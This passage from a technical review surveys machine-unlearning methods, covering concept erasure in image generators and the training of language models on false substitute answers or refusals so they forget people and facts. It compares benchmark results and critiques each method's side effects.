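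To test preservation, Kim and colleagues prompted the original and edited models for a person and checked whether CLIP ranked "person" above 80 unrelated labels. It did for 97% of the original model's images, 11% of STEREO's and 94% of ReCARE's. The strongest attack recovered nudity in 20% of images after STEREO and 11% after ReCARE. STEREO's robustness therefore did not require losing the ability to draw people.

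The scores depend on which model computes them. With SigLIP, another image-text model, AdvUnlearn's score rose from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest of any method, although the paper describes the ranking as consistent. ReCARE still scored higher than STEREO (0.40 versus 0.28). ReCARE may help less with donkeys, because the filter that discards the words closest to "horse" could also discard "donkey".

### Separating components

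In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) try to remove only the part of a concept that identifies it. They take the difference between the model's noise predictions with the concept's name and with an empty prompt, and train a small network to split it into four components. They also give the network versions of this difference made with different starting noise or a slightly altered text representation. During training, they swap components between versions and check the reconstruction, so that each component learns to respond to the starting noise, the text, both or neither. CoreUnlearn then changes the component that responds to the text but not to the starting noise, since a concept's identity should stay the same from one picture to the next.

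In a test on ten kinds of object, CoreUnlearn reduced a classifier's accuracy on the erased object from 90.5% to 9.4% and kept 87.8% accuracy on the others. The next-best method overall reduced accuracy on the erased object to 7.2% and kept 82.9% on the others. But the ten kinds include objects as dissimilar as fish, churches and parachutes, so the test provides little evidence about horses and donkeys. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that CoreUnlearn remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Its edit may be small partly because it isn't designed for robust erasure.

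### The smallest change in the output

TILDE starts from what the edited model should produce. Write p₀(x|y) for the original probability of image x given prompt y, and E(x) for a score that is high when the image shows the unwanted concept. Among all models that keep the average score below a chosen limit, George and colleagues look for the one closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The answer is

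p(x|y) = p₀(x|y) · exp(−βE(x)) / Z(y),

where β sets the strength of the erasure and Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the prompt "an animal in a field" gives a horse 50% of the time, a donkey 30% and a cow 20%. If βE is 4 for horses and zero for the others, the new shares are about 2%, 59% and 39%. Donkeys remain one and a half times as common as cows. A prompt that had produced only donkeys would give the same images as before. Forgetting horses therefore doesn't conflict with keeping donkeys at the level of outputs. It is hard, however, to make a network with shared weights produce these probabilities, and to find a score that distinguishes donkeys from horses.

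TILDE bases the score on CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's name, and sets it to zero below a threshold. In a test on the cartoon character Pikachu, removing the threshold cut accuracy on related characters from 76% to 8%. TILDE trains the model to generate images in proportion to their target probabilities. When George and colleagues instead trained the model to maximize a reward for forgetting, accuracy on unrelated concepts fell from 88% to 33%, because the model converged on a few safe images.

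On the four objects, TILDE removed the target from more images than DUO (97% against 91%) but kept related objects in fewer (72% against 76%). TILDE did better on both measures for characters (99% and 64%, against 97% and 46%) and styles (88% and 76%, against 56% and 49%). George and colleagues attribute the difficulty with objects to their tighter links with neighboring concepts, which fits the idea behind κ. Even so, the first result for Pikachu was not a fixed limit, since adding prompts about related characters to the training raised accuracy on those characters from 76% to 84%, with Pikachu still absent from 99% of images.

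## Making a language model forget people by teaching it false substitutes

An image generator that has forgotten horses can draw a donkey or an empty field instead. A language model that has forgotten where Stephen King was born also needs something to output instead. One option is to train it on a counterfactual answer, such as Beijing.

Here the counterfactual is the output rather than the input, so the difference between two answers, not two images, marks what the model should forget. Unlike an edited photograph, a counterfactual answer teaches the model to make a false statement. The main alternatives avoid this problem, since gradient ascent and similar methods only suppress the true answer, and refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

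### Replacing Harry with Jon

The approach began with *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which used altered inputs to try to make Llama-2-7B, an early open model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich rejected gradient ascent because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. Penalizing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mostly damage the model's knowledge of how people introduce themselves, and penalizing "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would just make "Hermione" the most likely answer.

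"Who's Harry Potter?" estimates what a model that had never been trained on the Harry Potter books would predict for each word in them. GPT-4 lists about 1,500 expressions typical of the books and suggests a generic replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Jon" for "Harry". The original model's predictions on the text with these replacements become the training labels for the unaltered text. The model therefore learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would continue a sentence about someone called Jon.

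Some hints of the books survive the translation. To remove them, Eldan and Russinovich trained a second copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more inclined to mention them. Write t for the score the original model gives a word after reading the translated text, and r for the second copy's score after reading the original text. The label is the word with the highest value of

t − α · max(0, r − t), with α = 5.

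Suppose "Ron" has t = 7 and r = 9, while "Sarah" has t = 6 and r = 5. "Ron" has the higher score on the translated text alone, but the formula lowers that score to 7 − 5 × 2 = −3 and leaves "Sarah" at 6, so "Sarah" becomes the label.

Replacing names also creates contradictions. If Harry says "my name is Harry" in the book, the labels teach the model that Harry calls himself Jon. Eldan and Russinovich reduced this problem by leaving repeated names out of the loss and lowering the scores of replacements for names that had already appeared.

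After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General ability declined slightly, and accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test fell from 57.7% to 55.7%. The procedure took about one hour of processor time. The model's original training had taken 184,000 hours, so retraining a model for comparison was not feasible.

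The edited model retained some knowledge of the books. It could still produce "Mudblood", their insult for wizards with non-magical parents, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily brought back facts about the main characters. The model also gave false answers, such as describing Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director when asked who he was.

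### Averaging over twenty other people

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, give this method a causal interpretation and use it to reduce the fabrication. Their example is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian. The facts of his life influence both what a text says about him and how the text continues. To remove that influence, they average over the lives he might have had:

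P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_e P(e) · P(Y | x, e).

Here x is the text so far, Y is its continuation, and e is one possible set of facts about Wattenbach. The formula has the same form as the one for a rabbit averaged over backgrounds. The model knows only Wattenbach's real life, so Liu and colleagues borrow the lives of other people:

1. Replace Wattenbach's name in the text with another person's.
2. Ask the original model to continue the text using what it knows about that other person.
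3. Wherever the other person's name appears in the predictions, change it back to Wattenbach's.

The procedure repeats this with 20 names, averages the predictions, and trains the model to match the average on Wattenbach's Wikipedia page. The third step prevents the confusion between Harry and Jon. The model should retain other facts on the page, such as the location of his birthplace, because the procedure never replaces the names in them.

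The resulting model answered more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people by indicating that the information was unavailable, although the researchers had not trained it to refuse. The averaging explains this. Suppose that under each of the 20 names, the model gives a 90% probability to that person's birthplace and 10% to a reply that the information is unavailable. If all the birthplaces differ, each averages 4.5%, while the "unavailable" reply stays at 10% and becomes the most likely.

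Using a single substitute name, however, gave a model closer to the retrained one. A retrained model tends to put most of its probability on one guess, while averaging over several names spreads it over many. An engineer may therefore have to choose between matching the retrained model and avoiding made-up answers.

Liu and colleagues left out celebrities. Facts about a celebrity appear in many documents and involve many other people, so they considered it impractical to remove those facts without damaging the model.

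### Rewarding a false answer and penalizing the true one

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) introduce AltPO in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They have the model write five plausible false answers to each question whose answer it should forget. They then apply the DPO loss, with each false answer as the preferred output and the true answer as the rejected one. A second loss term continues ordinary training on questions from the retain set.

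Their closest rival is NPO, from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which keeps only the penalty on the true answer y:

L = −(2/β) log σ( −β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ).

At the start of training, NPO pushes down the log-probability of the true answer as hard as gradient ascent does. With β at 1, the push weakens to about 18% of its original strength once the true answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start. This makes NPO more stable than gradient ascent, but like gradient ascent, it doesn't teach the model a replacement answer.

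Mekala and colleagues tested these methods on TOFU, which has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Experimenters first train a model on all 4,000 questions, then make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, experimenters can easily retrain a model without them.

TOFU measures forgetting by how strongly a model favors the true answer to each question over false versions of it. A statistical test compares these values with the retrained model's, and the p-value serves as the "forget quality". Anything above 0.05 counts as a success. A separate utility score covers the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. Mekala and colleagues added a third measure, the share of answers to forgotten questions that a language model judges sensible and consistent with the question. These are the results for forgetting 20 authors:

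| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Sensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO toward refusals | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO without the penalty on the true answer | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Neither signal is enough alone. NPO forgets about as well as AltPO but often produces nonsense. The paper's ablation gives NPO 0.52 for sensible answers instead of 0.20, so it is unclear how far NPO trails AltPO on this measure. Rewarding false answers without penalizing the true one keeps the answers sensible but leaves the old knowledge easy to detect. Ordinary training on the false answers, which is even closer to Eldan and Russinovich's approach, also failed, with a forget quality of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. This makes sense because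 a model can learn to give one false answer and still rank the true one far above every other alternative.

The number of false answers mattered too. Forget quality was 0.06 with one false answer per question, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. But the differences among the passing scores mean little. Forget quality is a p-value, and if two models behaved alike, it would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.74 isn't clearly better than 0.25.

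Mekala and colleagues hope that several competing answers will lower the model's confidence enough for a filter to catch its replies. With five alternatives, the model gave its own answers about forgotten authors an average probability of 0.78, compared with 0.89 for the retrained model, a difference so small that a filter would have trouble using it.

### Later tests on TOFU

*Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reran AltPO five times on the same task. In the best run, forget quality was 0.58, which is still a pass, but utility was only 0.56.

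Two of AltPO's developers also worked on *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which reports much less favorable results for the method. *OpenUnlearning* combines measures of forgetting, privacy and utility in a harmonic mean, so one low score pulls down the overall score. AltPO and NPO both scored 0.15 overall, while SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, scored 0.53. AltPO scored 0.95 on utility but 0.06 on privacy.

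The privacy score measures how closely a model matches the retrained model under membership inference attacks. AltPO scored 0.63 on forgetting, where a higher score means less remaining knowledge, while the retrained model scored 0.31. AltPO therefore made the true answers less likely than they are for a model that never saw them, which an attacker can use as evidence that someone removed them. Dorna and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods depends heavily on how the scores are combined.

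*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) raises the broader objection that forget quality is measured only on a fixed list of answers. When the researchers tested answers generated by a retrained model, the unlearned models assigned them much lower probabilities than other retrained models did. A model can therefore pass TOFU's test and still answer questions about the forgotten authors quite differently from a model never trained on data about them.

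### Two hundred public figures

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, tested these methods on real people. They used the benchmark from *RWKU* (2024), which targets facts about 200 famous people. The model learned these facts in its original training, so nobody has to teach them first. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the targets, more than half of which are adversarial attempts to extract the facts, and more than 11,000 questions about facts the model should keep. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the latter as covering people and things related to the target, which makes them a demanding test of whether unlearning damages the model's knowledge of related subjects.

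Ye and colleagues define the retain cost as the loss on the retain questions divided by the loss on the forget questions. In their experiments, plain counterfactual tuning is ordinary training on invented biographical passages, and counterfactual DPO prefers such passages to the model's original description of the person. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with the retain cost for a second model, Mistral-7B, in the last column:

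| Method | Forget score | Retain score | Retain cost | Retain cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO toward refusals | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Counterfactual DPO | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
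| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

A ratio above 1 means that plain tuning did more damage to the facts it should have kept than to those it should have removed.

The ratio is an imperfect measure because damage needn't grow in proportion to forgetting. AltPO forgot more than any other method here, and a gentler setting might have had a lower ratio. A fairer comparison is between NPO and counterfactual DPO, which forgot about equally well but had retain scores of 0.731 and 0.410. Ye and colleagues used one random seed, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but this one is large. The three counterfactual methods also have the highest ratios on both models. The models date from 2024 and are much smaller than current ones, so the size of the ratios may not carry over.

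### When the substitutes contradict one another

Ye and colleagues attribute part of the damage to "knowledge conflict", meaning inconsistency among the false passages. In an explicit conflict, one passage has Stephen King born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. Implicit conflicts are harder to spot. For example, changing King's father in one passage and his grandfather in another can produce an impossible family tree.

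The test compares the gradients from pairs of passages. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they push the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages about a person had a negative similarity, compared with nearly half of the pairs of false passages.

A small example shows how such conflicts arise. Suppose the model chooses among three birthplaces: the true one, Beijing and London. When it trains on one answer, the gradient with respect to the three scores is the list of current probabilities, minus 1 for that answer. At the start, the probabilities might be (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The gradients are then

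- for Beijing: (0.98, −0.99, 0.01)
- for London: (0.98, 0.01, −0.99).

Their similarity is about 0.48, so they mostly agree, because both reduce the probability of the true answer. Once that answer is down to 0.02 and the other two are at 0.49 each, the similarity is almost −1. Contradictory substitutes therefore cooperate in removing the truth and begin to fight only when it has nearly gone. (Ye and colleagues took their measurements after 100 steps of training on false passages.)

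Training should also settle near an even split between Beijing and London, because the two gradients average to zero when those answers are equally likely and the true answer has no probability left. Mekala and colleagues wanted this uncertainty when they gave each question five different answers. AltPO trains on conflicting answers by design, yet it damages retained knowledge less than half as much as plain tuning does. Conflict may add to the damage, but it can't explain why the counterfactual methods differ so much from one another. The penalty on the true answer, which plain tuning lacks, seems at least as important.

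### False answers to unrelated questions

The second problem that Ye and colleagues identify is "hallucination spillover", in which a model trained on false statements about one person starts making false statements about other things. They measured it with HaluEval, a collection of general questions with responses that people have labeled as accurate or hallucinated. These are the shares of cases without hallucination:

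| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal training | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| DPO toward refusals | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |
| Counterfactual DPO | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 0.706 |

On Llama, the three counterfactual methods do far worse than the rest. On Mistral, plain tuning does only slightly worse than using DPO to train the model to refuse, but plain tuning also makes the model forget less than any other method does.

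It is less clear what the scores measure. Ye and colleagues distinguish spillover from ordinary forgetting, but their formula counts any increase in wrong answers on unrelated questions, including wrong answers caused by lost knowledge. Models trained with the counterfactual methods had lost a lot of knowledge. Ye and colleagues attribute the high refusal scores on Llama to HaluEval favoring models that refuse too much. A better test would take questions that the edited model can no longer answer and count how often it invents an answer instead of saying it doesn't know.

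In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) object to false substitutes even when they work as intended, because an invented fact misleads the user more than an admission of ignorance does. They think an honest model should consistently say that it doesn't know.

Training a model to refuse questions doesn't guarantee that it forgets the answers. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained this way could refuse many questions about dangerous biology and still pick the right answers on a multiple-choice test. They ask each question twice and count only the questions the model refuses both times. If a model refuses 80% of questions at first and refuses half of those again, its score is 40%. By this measure, their method, ReVa, scored nearly twice as high as the next best. ReVa starts from a model whose internal representations of the forgotten topic have been scrambled, then moves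 those representations toward the ones that accompany a refusal.

### Does consistency repair the damage?

To remove the conflicts, Ye and colleagues extract a profile of each person's verifiable attributes, such as birthplace, education and family. A language model replaces all the values at once, with instructions to keep them compatible, so someone born in Beijing also comes from China. The model then writes 500 passages from the false profile, and a program rejects any that depart from it. With these passages, almost no pair of gradients had a negative similarity, and the average similarity was 0.694. Some of that increase may come from the passages repeating the same few facts.

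They then trained Llama-3-8B on mixtures of consistent passages and the original ones. The retain costs in the table can be calculated from the other scores and the original model's results. TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Consistent passages | Forget score | Retain score | Retain cost | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 | 0.476 |
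| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 | 0.482 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 | 0.478 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 | 0.441 |

Fully consistent passages improved forgetting substantially and left the retain score almost unchanged. With 90% consistent passages, forgetting was no better than with none. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of conflicting passages removes the benefit. But the 90% mixture had the best retain score in the table, and its retain cost was nearly as low as that of the fully consistent set, so partial consistency did help by their main measure. The drop in the forget score between 90% and 100% also comes from a single run.

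A bigger concern is that plain tuning without repair has a retain cost of 0.80 here but 1.30 in the main comparison, even though the model and benchmark are the same. This unexplained gap of 0.50 is more than three times the improvement from full consistency. Even the repaired method's retain cost, 0.65, is about twice that of NPO.

Ye and colleagues didn't rerun HaluEval after the repair, so it is unknown whether consistent falsehoods spill over less. The other tests give little reason to expect that they do. The score on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, barely moved (0.510 to 0.513), and the TriviaQA score fell from 0.475 to 0.441. The model may also learn a consistent false biography more thoroughly than a contradictory one.

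The repair also adds work that gradient ascent and refusal training don't require, because somebody has to generate and check hundreds of passages for each person.

### Facts the model never knew

AltPO preserved utility completely in its developers' tests on TOFU but lost more than 40% of the retain score in tests on celebrities. Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this. TOFU uses invented authors, so few other facts depend on them, whereas famous people are the cases Liu and colleagues considered impractical. On TOFU, AltPO also trains the model on the retain set during unlearning, and the utility score is partly based on the same questions. That score also isn't designed to detect a general tendency to make things up.

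TOFU also avoids a difficulty of real deletion requests, because its forget set contains exactly the facts that the experimenters taught the model. A person who asks a company to delete their information can't see what the model has learned about them, so the forget set may not match it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, call this mismatch "forget-set misalignment".

They reproduced it with 20 of TOFU's authors. The model learned ten facts about each author, and the deletion request covered only five of them. In a second version, the request also included five facts that the model had never learned. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent:

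| Facts | Before | After, learned facts only | After, unlearned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not in the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Facts left out of the request became less likely only by about as much as facts about other authors did, so forgetting some facts about a person didn't make the model forget the rest. Including facts in the request that the model had never learned barely improved forgetting, and it did much more damage to what the model knew about other authors.

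To first order, a step of gradient ascent with size η raises the loss on the retain set by

η ⟨g_F, g_R⟩,

where g_F and g_R are the gradients for the forget set and the retain set, and the brackets stand for their inner product. Kim and colleagues split g_F into the part from learned facts and the part from facts the model had never learned, and found that the second part caused most of the damage. The birthplace example suggests one reason. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.995, the gradient for that answer is tiny, but if it gives the answer 0.01, the gradient is more than a hundred times as large. Early in training, the facts with nothing to erase would then dominate the update.

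The same arithmetic may contribute to the drawbacks of counterfactual tuning. A false substitute is by design an answer to which the model assigns a low probability, so training on it starts with a large gradient.

The problem also affects forget sets for real people. The celebrity benchmark gets its training text by prompting the model to write what it has learned about each person. When Kim and colleagues applied a similar procedure to TOFU's fictitious authors, 68% of the resulting forget set was material the model had not learned. The share is probably lower for celebrities, because models learn far more about them.

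The CONFS method prompts the model for information about a person, breaks the reply into single facts, and asks follow-up questions about each. It keeps only the facts that the model repeats consistently. This reduced the share outside the model's knowledge only to 54%. Even so, with gradient ascent, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.85 on retained questions, compared with 0.38 for the other procedure, and 0.37 on forgotten questions, compared with 0.59.

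Kim and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, but not false substitutes, for which a mismatch between the data and what the model knows could be worse. Ye and colleagues build their consistent profiles from a written biography, which may contain facts the model never learned. If the model doesn't know where someone went to school, teaching it a false school removes nothing and adds a falsehood. An engineer could avoid this by replacing only facts the model can already state, whether by training, by writing the new answer directly into the weights, or with CiPO, a newer method for models that reason before they answer.

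## Replacing the reasoning as well as the answer

CiPO is a method for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A fact that the model was meant to forget can surface in this reasoning as well as in the answer. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a reasoning model is prompted to respond as if it had never known about a person. The final answer is evasive, but the reasoning before it uses retained information about him and includes a reminder not to refer to him.

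A false answer is of little use if the reasoning before it contains the true one. CiPO therefore trains the model on a false answer together with reasoning that leads to it.

### How facts survive in the reasoning

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) extended the TOFU questions about invented authors to reasoning models. They asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 similar questions about real authors, then had GPT-4o write reasoning in the same style for the invented ones. They trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the questions, reasoning and answers, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors.

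R-TOFU scores forgetting from 0 to 1, separately for answers and reasoning. Both scores fall as the model's text gets closer to the original, and the reasoning score also includes GPT-4o's judgment of how much the reasoning reveals. In one test of forgetting 1% of the authors, the researchers trained the model to answer "I don't know" but did not train it on the reasoning. The model scored 0.92 for forgetting in its answers and only 0.08 in its reasoning.

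Gradient ascent on the reasoning alone made the model forget more of the answers than gradient ascent on the answers alone (0.57 against 0.37). This makes sense if the model relies on its earlier steps to reach an answer. But it doesn't always need them, because when the researchers made it skip its reasoning or cut it to a short phrase, it again gave some answers that had seemed forgotten.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* that a leak in the reasoning does not reliably measure what the weights still hold. They applied NPO only to the answers of a model that had memorized a phrase about each of 60 invented authors. Given the start of a phrase, the model completed it in 60% of its answers and 83% of its reasoning. They then replaced the reasoning with a short neutral phrase, without changing the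 weights. The rate for answers fell to 37%, but in a second training run the same replacement raised it to 100%. Whatever its cause, the leak still matters to the person whose data appears in the reasoning.

### Refusing or scrambling

ReasonedIDK, introduced with R-TOFU, replaces the original reasoning with a plausible attempt that becomes increasingly hesitant and ends in "I don't know". The model trains on these texts in the ordinary way, along with examples from the retain set. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, ReasonedIDK scored 0.68 for answers and 0.53 for reasoning. At 10%, the scores fell to 0.39 and 0.18.

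R²MU, from Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, scrambles the model's internal representations instead. It builds on RMU, an older method that pushes a layer's activations on the forget set toward a random vector u. R²MU also has the model write reasoning r about the forgotten material and scrambles the activations for that. Leaving out the averages over examples, the loss is

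L = L_RMU + α ‖M(r) − c u‖² + β ‖M(m) − M₀(m)‖².

M gives the activations in the model being trained, and M₀ gives those in the original model. The value of c sets the size of the random target, and m is reasoning from solved math problems. The last term is meant to preserve the model's ability to reason.

Wang and colleagues tested this on dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. After RMU, 19.7% of the model's reasoning still revealed relevant information, compared with 1.0% after R²MU. Average accuracy on three math and science tests after R²MU was 52.6%, close to the original model's 52.7%, but it fell to zero when the last term was removed.

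Protecting math didn't keep the model coherent on the forgotten topic. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested R²MU on R-TOFU and found incoherent output for at least 95% of the questions about forgotten authors. In one case, the reasoning consisted of repeated punctuation marks and the model never reached an answer.

### How CiPO makes its substitutes

Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, object that scrambling damages the model's reasoning, and that a consistent refusal can tell an attacker which facts someone removed. Their method works as follows:

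1. The original model reads a question and its true answer, then writes a plausible false answer that changes every fact.
2. The same model reads the question with the false answer presented as true, and writes reasoning that leads to it.
3. During a warm-up, the model trains in the ordinary way on the false reasoning and answers.
4. In each later round, the current model answers the forget questions again. Training then makes the false version more likely relative to this new output.

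Because the model writes its own substitutes, they match its usual style, which should make training more stable. In one example, the question asks for the name of a male author born in Taipei on April 15, 1992. The true answer is Wei-Jun Chen and the substitute is Shun-Lin Kao. The false reasoning includes a supposed double-check of Kao's birth date and gives him a genre and two books. The model therefore learns several false statements in place of one fact, and to present them as verified.

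The goal, expressed with the do-operator, is to cut the influence of the forgotten data on both the reasoning and the answer. The first step doesn't fully do this, because the model uses the true answer to choose a false one that differs from it. If a question has only two possible answers, anyone who knows the method can infer the true answer from the false one.

### The loss and the ablation

Write y* for the false reasoning and answer to a question q, and y for the model's own output at the start of the round. The preference loss is SimPO, a variant of DPO:

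L_pref = −log σ( (β/|y*|) log π(y*|q) − (β/|y|) log π(y|q) − γ ).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y, and γ is a margin by which the false version should lead. The full loss in round t is

L = [t > T] · L_pref + α L_false + ω L_retain.

The bracket is 0 during the T rounds of warm-up and 1 afterward. L_false is the ordinary training loss on the false versions, and L_retain is the loss on the retain set.

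Unlike DPO, SimPO has no frozen reference model, which would still contain the forgotten fact. SimPO also divides each text's log-probability by its length, because reasoning varies so much in length. A 400-token text with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token has a total of −200, while a 100-token text at −1 per token has a total of −100. Comparing totals would favor the shorter text, even though its tokens are less likely on average.

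Because the algorithm samples new outputs each round, it trains against whatever the model currently leaks. But it doesn't check whether an output leaks anything, so it still pushes the model toward the one fixed substitute even if the model has already switched to a refusal or a different false answer.

In the ablation, where the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the warm-up alone kept utility high but produced almost no forgetting. Removing the preference loss from the full method weakened forgetting the most. Reusing a fixed set of the model's outputs instead of sampling new ones also weakened it substantially. Removing either the warm-up or L_false reduced both utility and forgetting in the answers.

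The ablation doesn't test CiPO's training procedure with refusals as the preferred outputs. ReasonedIDK uses no preference loss or fresh sampling, so any advantage CiPO has over it may come from the training procedure rather than the false answers.

### Results on invented authors

Li and colleagues trained their own starting model on R-TOFU, because the one released with the benchmark had lost most of its general abilities. Higher is better in every column:

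| Method | Utility, 1% | Answers forgotten, 1% | Reasoning forgotten, 1% | Utility, 10% | Answers forgotten, 10% | Reasoning forgotten, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| ReasonedIDK | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| R²MU | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| CiPO | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

CiPO keeps the most utility of the three methods, but it doesn't always forget the most. ReasonedIDK forgets more when unlearning 1% of the authors, and R²MU removes more from the reasoning when unlearning 10%.

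R²MU's lead may partly reflect the measure, which gives high scores to any text unlike the original. Maccoby and Wang found that R²MU's incoherent output scored higher than their own method's coherent refusals on the text-similarity parts of the reasoning score for 96% of questions. However, R²MU may not have collapsed as badly in the CiPO experiment, where it scored 0.51 for forgetting 10% of the answers. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report 0.93 for R²MU on the same split in *GUARD*. These results differ so much that it is hard to say which method removes more.

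These scores can't show that removal is complete, either. Answers from a model never trained on the invented authors still have a word overlap of 0.40 with the correct answers, because answers to the same question share many words. The answer score includes this overlap, so even that model could score no higher than about 0.82.

### Real people

In a test on facts about real people, CiPO did not completely remove knowledge from both the reasoning and the answer, although the paper's abstract says it does. The test used 260 questions about public figures, such as when Daniel Defoe was born. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had answered all of them correctly twice, which avoided teaching the model falsehoods about facts it never knew. Half the questions, chosen at random, formed the forget set.

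| Method | Forget accuracy | Leakage in reasoning | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ReasonedIDK | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| R²MU | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| CiPO | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

After CiPO, the model still answers about a third of the forget questions correctly, and its reasoning leaks more than half as much as before. Retain accuracy rose by about three questions, which could easily be chance. Keeping it level is still a good result, since R²MU caused about as much forgetting but lowered retain accuracy by nine points. On a second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, CiPO lowered forget accuracy from 0.82 to 0.34 and retain accuracy from 0.78 to 0.74.

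These figures may understate the remaining leakage, because Li and colleagues used only greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. *Leak@k* (2025) warns that forgotten facts can return when a model samples its output at random, as chatbots usually do. For example, if the model gives the false answer a probability of 60% and the true one 40%, greedy decoding will never show the true answer, but a user who samples ten replies will almost certainly see it.

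In *STaR*, Zhou, Cong and colleagues (2026) recommend also testing models with their reasoning shortened or skipped. These settings brought back unlearned answers on R-TOFU. Li and colleagues report no such test, and they acknowledge in their ethics statement that adversarial prompts may still extract the facts.

### Did CiPO repair a damaged model?

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, the R-TOFU model's perplexity rose from 15 to 52 when Li and colleagues taught the model about the invented authors, and CiPO then reduced it to between 25 and 31. CiPO therefore seems to have undone part of the damage from that earlier training. But it also lowered accuracy on grade-school math, from 62% to between 56% and 61%.

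A control that continued training on the retain set alone would show whether the false substitutes contributed to the recovery. The test on real people could also help, because it starts from a model without this damage, but Li and colleagues don't report perplexity for that test.

Li and colleagues rejected the released R-TOFU model because it scored 0% on the math test and had a perplexity of 603. Yet their own model also scored 0% after NPO or any of the refusal methods, including ReasonedIDK, with perplexities between 484 and 883. These methods may all be that destructive, or some runs may have started from the rejected model by mistake. Yan and colleagues found much less damage from R-TOFU's refusal training. Their model still solved 47% of a set of harder math problems, down from 55%.

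### Invented facts and better refusals

Li and colleagues didn't measure whether CiPO makes the model invent facts on unrelated questions, the hallucination spillover seen with AltPO and similar methods. In their accuracy scores, an invented answer and "I don't know" are equally wrong. The stable retain accuracy suggests that the model doesn't start replacing facts it knows, but it doesn't show how the model handles questions it can't answer, where confident invention would do the most harm. CiPO could make such invention more likely, because it trains the model on false reasoning that includes claims of having checked the facts.

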